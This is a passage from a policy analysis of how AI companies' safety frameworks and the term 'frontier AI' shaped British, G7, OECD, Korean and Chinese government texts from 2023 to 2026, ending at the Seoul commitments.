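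There is strong evidence that officials borrowed the approach in the guide. The dates fit, the channel is well documented, the texts share unusual details, and the government acknowledged that companies were already using the approach. The evidence that officials borrowed from Anthropic in particular is weaker, because ARC Evals advised Anthropic and worked with the Taskforce, so it could have given both the idea of a buffer. Hogarth's September report, though, does not connect Christiano or ARC Evals with the drafting of the guide.

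### What China, South Korea and the others agreed to

On 26 October, the day before it published the guide, the government released a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The paper covers the dangers of advanced models and the need for more research into them. Its eight reviewers included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The paper was not government policy either. GO-Science, the government's science office, prepared an annex to it with help from more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. That work began months before Anthropic published its policy, so British concern about the most capable models predated the policy.

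The summit's main diplomatic text was the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries, including China and South Korea, and the European Union are listed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It contains three of the six elements in part and lacks the other three:

- Scope: partly present. The signatories single out frontier AI, but they also cover narrow systems with harmful capabilities, and much of the text is about AI in general.
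- Thresholds: absent. Countries may make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", so each can choose its own scheme.
- Testing: partly present, because the tests are not tied to any threshold. Developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through tests and evaluations.
- Safeguards that rise with thresholds: absent. The signatories mention only "other appropriate measures".
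- Halt promise: absent.
- Publication and outside checks: partly present. The signatories "encourage" transparency about developers' plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but do not ask for independent audits.

The British hosts knew about the elements missing from the Declaration, because they had published them five days earlier. Donelan, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, also put "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling" on the developers' agenda. Either the hosts never proposed these elements for the Declaration or other governments rejected them, and only the negotiating drafts could show which. In any case, a company's detailed procedure was unlikely to appear in a text that China, the United States and the EU all had to accept.

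A smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further on outside checks, agreeing with nine developers that government bodies would test new models before and after release. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists South Korea among the parties but not China. The commitments were soft, since the UK government said only that governments would "plan to" develop shared methods. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the study that became the International AI Safety Report.

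### Complaints about the companies' influence

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that big technology companies dominated the event. They said the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy, made a similar criticism of responsible capability scaling in *Figuring on Biggering*. He welcomed the recognition that size matters but objected to letting companies frame the problem. He argued that small groups harmed by a technology are easy to ignore, and pointed to asbestos, which governments took about a century to ban after the first warnings. A policy that adds safeguards as models grow does little for someone already treated unfairly by a small, ordinary system.

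In the UK government's press release of 27 October, Hogarth said the organisers had chosen frontier AI "very deliberately as these are the models which are most capable", and that more capable systems can bring more risk. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" before the summit. Neither statement shows that those stakeholders influenced the agenda as much as the companies did.

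The critics' view has a good deal of support in the guide, because most of its nine processes started as company practices or promises. But officials widened the companies' approach by telling developers to test for bias and discrimination, use experts on fairness, and consult outsiders when setting thresholds, partly because some groups might suffer more than others. MIRI criticised the government from the opposite direction, finding most of the requests reasonable but complaining that they left out independent risk assessment.

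### British policy since Bletchley

The government did not follow the guide with a law. Soon after the summit, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament, and she answered "No", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Britain kept to voluntary measures. It co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies made commitments on frontier AI safety. That September, the AI Security Institute announced an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers to speed up the design of safety frameworks, the kind of document that officials had drawn on for the 2023 guide.

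The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved its work away from the wider list of dangers that officials had drawn up in 2023 and closer to the companies' original list.

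METR warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and said it did not intend responsible scaling policies to replace regulation. The Labour government elected in July 2024 said in its first King's Speech that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

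## The term "frontier AI" in British, Korean and Chinese government texts

A government can adopt the term "frontier AI" without adopting AI developers' safety rules, or the reverse. British officials adopted the term in 2023, in wording close to the companies' own. South Korea's legislators wrote safety duties for roughly the same kind of model without using the term. In Chinese, the usual translation is an everyday word for anything cutting-edge, so its appearance in an official text is weak evidence that the text borrowed from AI developers.

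### Two definitions from July 2023

"Frontier AI" as a policy term dates largely from the summer of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could turn out to be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Foundation models are models that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as people from universities and think tanks.

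"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as ones that "could" have dangerous abilities, because such abilities may appear unexpectedly and a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows whether a model has them. The paper leaves out narrow models, such as one that only searches for toxic chemicals, because more targeted laws would suit those better in its view. It also acknowledges that its definition has a weakness, because someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it. Some coauthors would have preferred to define the frontier by new and broad abilities instead.

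The companies chose a definition closer to that alternative. According to Kennedy's *Frontier Model Forum*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic announced an industry body of that name on 26 July. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models, without reference to danger, as large-scale models that can perform many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

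Taken literally, the Frontier Model Forum's original definition covers no released model, because the best existing model can't exceed itself. Yet the Forum admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so its founders must have meant something looser. The Forum's *Our mission* revises the definition to include any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made this broader than the state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

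### How the British definition moves

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials said they had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

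The Forum's definition is the obvious corporate source. Both definitions contain the phrase "a wide variety of tasks" and make nearly the same comparison with the most advanced models. "Highly capable" appears in the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, and the law firm Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* traces much of the summit's focus to their paper. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote that paper, reviewed the government's discussion paper for the summit, and her co-author Jade Leung joined the Frontier AI Taskforce. The case for borrowing is strong, and Dolowitz and Marsh would call the result a combination.

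Officials added the word "match", a small change with a large effect. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows the difference.

| Definition | What puts a model in the class | Did GPT-4 belong in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety | Probably not, since the authors saw no such danger in current models but thought the next generation might pose it |
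| Google and the other founders of the Forum, July 2023 | It exceeds the best existing models | No |
| UK government, October 2023 | It matches or exceeds the best existing models | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, later version | It outperforms all others in wide use for at least a year | Yes |

The UK government's discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its main examples of frontier AI. How long they count as frontier AI depends on what "today's" means in the definition. If it means October 2023, every model as good as GPT-4 qualifies permanently, including small, cheap ones built later. If it means the day someone applies the definition, GPT-4 stopped qualifying when better models came out.

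British officials expected the frontier to move. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* described what the term covered "as of October 2023", and in the introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit officials promised to work out where the frontier was and where it might move. A later revision of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) shows that the government's wording had dropped "today's" by the Seoul summit of May 2024, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that it also covered "models or systems". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* then applied "frontier" to language models released as late as October 2025.

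Officials never have to update a definition like this. But a model that falls behind its rivals leaves the class without becoming any safer.

### Objections to the term, and a defence

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the term "frontier model" in July 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that keeps existing models out of regulation and public attention. He was right about the Forum's first definition if it is read literally. British officials answered part of his criticism by adding "match" to the definition, but they also put "sub-frontier foundation models" outside the scope of the summit. In September they had renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, replacing the name of a whole class of models with a name for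 only the most advanced of them.

Because the British definition shifts as the leading models improve, it causes most trouble with models that trail them. In Annex A, officials expected open-source models, which anyone can download, to go on improving behind the frontier. If one year's best model can help an amateur make a weapon, and an open-source model catches up with it two years later, the open-source model may well be the greater danger, since its developer can't take it back. But it falls outside the British definition if the leading models have moved on. The definition by Anderljung and colleagues would still cover it. They thought regulators would in time learn to identify training runs that could produce dangerous abilities without reaching the state of the art.

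The metaphor also flatters AI companies, because it suggests pioneers. Calling a company's models "frontier" makes it sound more adventurous than calling them "very large", so officials who adopt the term help to promote the company. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* sets out the harsher view that "frontier AI" is simply hype and draws attention away from actual harms towards hypothetical doomsday scenarios.

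The term also focuses regulators' attention on the few companies that can afford to train such models. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that regulators who depend on industry expertise may end up favouring the industry.

One argument for the term is that regulators need a way to single out the newest models. If new abilities appear in those models first, sometimes without warning, it makes sense to test them hardest, and a narrow scope spares smaller firms the cost of testing. The blog post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* calls the term "very helpful" for the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against limiting AI governance to them. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted urgent action on the risks of current systems, and British officials said they were dealing with bias and misinformation through other processes.

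This is a good defence if the term is used only to choose which models get extra tests. It is less convincing for a summit, where the choice of term also influenced what ministers discussed for two days.

### Why some drafters prefer "general-purpose" or "advanced"

A developer needs to know before training a model whether a law will apply to it, and can't know that if the answer depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. They suggested that one simple option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP. Because better algorithms would let more capable models fall below the threshold each year, they proposed that regulators might lower it over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses other elements that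 drafters can use, including measures of capability and the context in which a developer deploys the model.

"General-purpose AI" doesn't depend on a comparison with rivals, because a model that can do many kinds of task remains general-purpose however good its competitors become. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes it as a cornerstone category of the EU's AI Act. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the phrase because they had a narrower class in mind and didn't want readers to confuse it with the Act's category. "Advanced AI" is vaguer, which can help when many governments have to agree on a text. The G7 countries used it in their 2023 code of conduct.

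British officials changed their wording when they turned to possible legislation. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made the case for future binding duties on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI models". This phrase is the first half of the government's summit definition of frontier AI, without the comparison to the best models of the day.

Using so many names causes confusion. People who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" hard to tell apart.

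### Korean: a loanword and a legal category

Korean writers can spell the English word out in Korean letters, as 프런티어 AI (*peureontieo* AI). Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act instead uses a computation threshold to determine which systems have safety duties, and officials call the systems above it 고성능 AI (*goseongneung* AI), or "high-performance AI". This phrase lacks the romantic connotations of "frontier" and implies no comparison with rival models.

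In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Lee (2026) traces the label to a draft of the decree implementing the Act, and complains that it added to existing confusion. The Act also regulates 고영향 AI, "high-impact AI", a category that depends on where people use a system, for example in energy or transport. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a note on the Act's entry into force, lists both categories alongside generative AI. Both labels begin with the syllable for "high", and a single system could fall under both. Lee also describes 10^26 as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, but the legal threshold refers to the total computation used in training.

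The press translates the Korean label loosely. When the Act took effect in January 2026, Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, wrote of "high-performance — or so-called frontier, AI systems". The two terms are not equivalent, because the Korean category has a fixed threshold and can be empty, while the British definition always covers at least the best model in existence. The Korean government believed at the time that no model in Korea or abroad met the legal criteria, which would put every frontier model of January 2026 outside the Korean category.

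South Korea had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its officials knew the English term well. Their preference for another label in legal matters seems deliberate and sensible, since companies must be able to apply the law in advance. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the example in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, but because it is a round power of ten, the match is weak evidence that the threshold came from that particular paper.

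Financial regulators have used the words more loosely. On 22 May 2026 the Financial Services Commission, which oversees Korean banks and insurers, met security chiefs and experts to discuss cyber threats. Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) gives the meeting's Korean title, which includes 고성능 AI, the label officials also use for Article 32. In English, the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) uses "advanced AI models". The meeting discussed the threat from Anthropic's model Mythos, and concern about it did not depend on how much computation was used to train it. About two weeks later, the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies* (2026) referred to the threat from "frontier AI".

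By September a government team had the term in its name. Financial News' *"Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) reported that the Financial Services Commission's "Frontier AI Situation Response Team" held its fifth meeting on 3 September. The Commission was relaxing a rule that makes financial companies keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, so that some of them could use frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own security. The Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) announced that 75 companies could now apply, up from 49, and that the Commission would select 15. Those companies must set up internal controls and report what they learn about the threat from attackers using frontier AI.

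The September announcement describes frontier AI as both a useful tool and a danger but does not define it. Financial News used "Claude Mythos-level" as its standard, which is relative, like the British one, and will become outdated in the same way. The Commission had adopted the developers' term to regulate their customers, and its announcement placed no duties on the developers.

### Chinese: an ordinary word for "cutting-edge"

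The Chinese phrase 前沿人工智能 (*qianyan rengong zhineng*) translates "frontier AI" well, but *qianyan* was common in official language long before 2023. In 2016, for example, Xi Jinping urged scientists to "face the world's frontiers of science and technology" (面向世界科技前沿). A ministry that praises *qianyan* AI may therefore be encouraging the development of advanced AI without referring to the concept in developers' safety frameworks.

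Two invented sentences show the difference:

- 加快前沿人工智能技术研发: "Speed up research on cutting-edge AI technology."
- 前沿人工智能模型发布前应当通过危险能力测试: "Frontier AI models shall pass dangerous-capability tests before release."

The same four-syllable word for AI follows *qianyan* in both sentences, but only the second sets apart a class of models and attaches a duty to it. A translator who used "frontier AI" for both, or "cutting-edge AI" for both, would hide this difference from English readers. A definition, threshold or duty near the word is evidence that it refers to a distinct class of models.

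Some of the main Chinese texts open by discussing AI in general. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China submitted to a UN commission in Chinese (China, 2025), opens by describing AI as 人类发展新领域, "a new area of human development". The English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), opens with almost the same phrase and presents the framework as a way to carry out the Initiative.

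TC260's lists of risks and technical measures do not single out frontier models. In its governance measures, however, the committee proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. The first group sounds much like frontier AI, but TC260 does not call it that or give a figure for the threshold, so a search for *qianyan* ("frontier") would miss it.

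China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the English term. The version published by the UK government puts 'frontier' in quotation marks and extends it to some narrow AI that could cause harm. A later Chinese text that uses *qianyan* for a defined class of models might therefore draw on the Declaration's wording rather than any company's policy.

The clearest use of "frontier AI" as a defined class in a Chinese-led text comes from outside government. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had a writing group from Chinese institutions, co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge, and contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. The group stated that its conclusions represent no country's position. The paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where the harm could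 be widespread and hard to reverse. It defines frontier AI by capability, not by a fixed amount of computation, and includes specialised models as well as the agents and robots that developers build on them. This definition is broader than the British one and closer to the wording China signed at Bletchley.

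## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Biden administration persuaded seven American companies to promise precautions with their next models. That October the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct that repeats much of the wording of those promises. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, now collects companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. The code thus brought developers' risk management into an intergovernmental text as it stood before any developer had published capability thresholds or a promise to halt development.

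### What the companies promised at the White House

The first seven companies to make voluntary AI commitments to the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more had joined in September 2023.

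The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, report what their models could and couldn't do, and develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

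Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The administration said in the document containing the commitments that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

### From eight commitments to eleven actions

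The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. It published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code lists eleven actions, eight of which correspond to the White House commitments.

| White House commitment, July 2023 | Action in the Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Main change |
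|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | More risks to test for, including threats to democratic values |
| 2. Share information about dangers | 4. Share information and report incidents | Incident reports added |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | Physical security, servers and datasets added |
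| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | Rewards become one option to consider |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | 7. Mark AI-generated content | All content, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 3. Report the same things | Risks to human rights added |
| 7. Research societal risks | 8. Research societal, safety and security risks | Disinformation and environmental effects added |
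| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 9. Do the same | UN development goals added |
| None | 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | New |
| None, though commitment 2 mentions shared standards | 10. Help develop technical standards | Expanded into a separate action |
| None, though commitment 7 mentions privacy | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Largely new |

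The two texts also share odd details of wording that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have come up with independently. Both tell companies to test for cyberattack abilities, then add that such abilities may have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Both call for protection against insiders "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

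The code also contains a sentence that appears to be left over from the White House commitments. It begins "Organizations making these commitments should also endeavor", which made sense when companies were making commitments. The wording is awkward in the code, which the G7 describes as voluntary guidance and which addresses organisations that may never have endorsed it.

The timing and the United States' role in both documents support the same conclusion. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* said that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". Inflection had signed those commitments and had reason to be pleased with their success, but the texts support its claim. The G7 itself named the OECD's AI Principles as a source and did not mention the White House. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the code is a combination that includes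 copied passages.

It is less certain that the companies wrote those passages. The administration brokered the commitments, and their text doesn't show who drafted which sentence. The shared wording shows that the G7 drew on a document that companies had accepted, but not necessarily on company policy.

The G7's additions mostly reflect values its governments had already stated. Under the code, organisations should test for threats to human rights and privacy and respect the rule of law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the wider G7 package similarly, as a way to promote human-centred design and safeguard individual rights. Other additions concern severe dangers. The White House list already included chemical, biological and radiological risks, and the G7 added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and chain reactions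 that could affect an entire city.

### No thresholds and no halt promise

The code meets the six elements of a frontier safety framework unevenly. It applies only to "the most advanced AI systems", but the G7 gives no way to identify them. Under the code, organisations should test systems at "several checkpoints", with independent outsiders involved, and publish red-teaming results for significant new releases. Their measures should be "commensurate to the risks", a general rule of proportion rather than a set of safeguards chosen in advance. The code has no capability, compute or measurable risk thresholds.

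One sentence in the code comes close to a promise to halt. It says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that, among other things, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and it calls these uses "not acceptable". Read strictly, that would rule out releasing a model that substantially helps people make biological weapons. But the G7 doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as substantial, who decides, or what a developer should do with a model already in training. The sentence is closer to a red line than to a capability threshold, because it lists things that must not happen but gives no test that would trigger a decision.

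The simplest explanation for the gaps is that the G7 code was based largely on the older White House commitments, which also contained no thresholds or promise to halt. Ignorance of these elements can't fully explain their omission, though, because the UK is a G7 member and its officials had published a guide containing both three days before the code came out. Perhaps the G7 text was too far along to change, or some members objected.

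A frontier safety framework would fit most naturally under Action 5, on risk management policies. A developer could satisfy this action with a published framework that includes thresholds and a promise to halt, or with a policy that has neither.

### How the reporting framework works

In the code, the G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. They gave this task to the OECD, which tested a draft questionnaire on 20 organisations between July and September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* lists the ten countries those organisations came from, which do not include South Korea or China. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI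 Code* names 13 developers that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The fullest outside account of the first year comes from Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects information;
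- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it tells people that content comes from AI;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- how it uses AI for wider human benefit.

An organisation could report if it was based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. Organisations based in other countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI could also report. The OECD defined "advanced AI" broadly and accepted organisations that only deploy it, so they did not have to build frontier models, or any models.

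The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* provides for little checking of what organisations report. Organisations attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD publishes their answers in full on its website. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but without routine checks, outsiders would probably have to discover the problem. The OECD also says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

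The first version of the OECD framework set no page limit and asked open-ended questions, which made answers hard to compare. For example, two hypothetical developers might be asked when they regard a risk as unacceptable. One writes that it will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its filters. The other writes that it takes all risks seriously and applies safeguards in proportion. Both reports go online because both developers have answered the question. A careful reader can see that only the first developer has a threshold and a condition for release, but can't tell from the form whether it keeps to them.

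### The 2025 reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025, and 24 organisations had reported by late November. By Bogen and colleagues' count, Japanese organisations wrote nine of these reports and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had one each. The OECD's own total for the year is 25.

All of the seven original White House signatories except Meta and Inflection were among the 24 reporting organisations. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, Anthropic's at 10, and OpenAI's and Google's at about 30 each. Length is a poor measure of quality, particularly because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Several marked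 multiple questions "not applicable".

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* presents early findings from the first 19 reports. All the participants said they used several layers of protection. Larger companies often focused on risks to society, such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own industries. Companies that serve consumers tended to publish information about their models, while those that sell to other businesses often gave it only to clients. Watermarking and similar tools were still at an early stage, and a few big technology companies were leading their adoption.

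*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a longer analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covered 20 reports. When it came out in September 2025, the OECD (2025) announced, based on what the organisations had written about themselves, that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure".

### The 2026 round

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only deploy them. The OECD (2026) said the changes extended the framework beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized companies. It listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Many were French, including Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list, but Anthropic and Google were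 not. The changes make the framework a broader survey of AI governance and less of a tool for monitoring the few companies whose promises had shaped the code.

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. It first asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, but in November it set a later cut-off of 15 January 2027. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* had called the first year's result modest, and 31 is only a small improvement.

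Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so the OECD can count answers more easily. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Eight assessed the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, and not only the model. Such gaps were harder to see when every organisation wrote a free-form essay. Counting still has limits, because both of the invented developers above could tick a box saying that they set risk thresholds.

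### Korean and Chinese participation

The only Korean organisation among the 24 was Fayston Preparatory School, which is not an AI developer. Neither NAVER, which has published its own frontier safety framework, nor Samsung was among them. Fayston is also on the list of pledges for version 2.0, and the two companies are again absent. Because that list records only pledges, it does not establish which organisations were among the 31 that reported by September 2026.

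No Chinese organisation was among the 24, and the list of pledges includes no major Chinese AI developer. South Korean developers could have reported, because South Korea belongs to the OECD, but they did not. China belonged to none of the eligible groups when the framework opened, so companies based there could not have reported. The lack of Chinese reports is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese developers think of the code.

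### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD also refers companies to the code in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how businesses should look for harm that they cause, contribute to or are linked to through suppliers and customers. Each step in the guidance begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. For the first step, on company policy, the table lists parts of actions 4, 5 and 7 of the Hiroshima code. For the second, on finding and assessing harm, it lists actions 1, 2, 6 and 7. South Korea's AI Basic Act appears in both tables, but no Chinese framework does. The OECD warns that listing provisions together does not mean they are equivalent.

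In a box of high-risk uses, the OECD guidance includes AI that could lower the barriers to developing, designing or acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it cites the Hiroshima code as one of its sources. The phrase about lowering barriers comes from the first White House commitment, in which companies agreed to test their most powerful new models for this risk. The OECD now presents it to businesses in general as a warning sign.

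Unlike the G7, the OECD advises companies to set thresholds for acceptable risk. The companies should use them to rate severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, and to decide how to respond or when to investigate further. These risk thresholds are not numerical and do not depend on a model's abilities. The OECD also expects a company that is causing harm to stop or prevent the activity responsible. This resembles AI developers' promises to halt. However, the idea probably did not come from developers, because it is part of the OECD's general approach to responsible business, which it had already applied in guidance published in 2018.

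### Whether reporting spreads good practice

Supporters of the framework expect companies to learn from one another's reports. Bogen and colleagues think public reporting can also help companies agree on terms and methods, and give customers and policymakers a view of the whole industry. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants found the process useful for building skills and coordinating work internally. Salesforce, one of the reporting companies, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that reporting can help a business compete.

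These benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to report. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. A company that found the exercise pointless would probably not have been among them. Better coordination inside a company also doesn't show that it learned from a rival. Clearer evidence that practices spread would be a company changing its tests after reading another's report.

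The opposing worry is that an international organisation can turn companies' descriptions of themselves into a norm without establishing that the practices work. Companies agree to promises, the G7 recommends much the same measures to everyone, companies report that they follow them, and the OECD publishes the results as evidence of progress. The OECD's guidance then suggests that businesses dealing with a high-risk AI supplier find out whether it has committed to standards such as the Hiroshima code, so a promise that began with the companies can count in their favour.

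The worry that companies' wording will become the standard is better founded for the code than for the reports. The G7 turned wording that companies had accepted into advice for a whole industry, and 57 countries now belong to a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process. But the governments also added human rights and data protection, so the code is more than a company document. The reports are too few and too varied to set a standard. The OECD's disclaimers are clear, and in its guidance it advises businesses to ask suppliers what harms they have found and what they have done about them, as well as what they have committed to.

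The summaries are the part most likely to mislead readers. If 20 of 26 organisations report a practice, it is probably common, but it may still be ineffective. Bogen and colleagues want stronger verification. The OECD could start by checking a sample of the answers against company records, since it already reserves the right to request non-public supporting information.

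## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, and what governments did next

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In them, 16 AI companies accepted thresholds and a promise to halt, neither of which was in the G7 code of October 2023. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on thresholds too. Most of the companies have since published a framework, but governments did not agree on any thresholds at either of the next two summits.

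### The companies that signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first 16 companies. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) names the four newcomers.

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
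|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | NAVER, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

Britain co-hosted the summit, but the table lists no British company because London-based Google DeepMind signed as part of Google. In early 2025, METR still listed seven of the 20 companies as having published no framework, though three of those had only just signed.

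### What they promised, paragraph by paragraph

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. Among earlier documents, the UK government's guide of October 2023 usually has the closest wording to these paragraphs. In a few places, a company's framework is closer, such as the one OpenAI (2023) published that December.

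| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Nearest earlier wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
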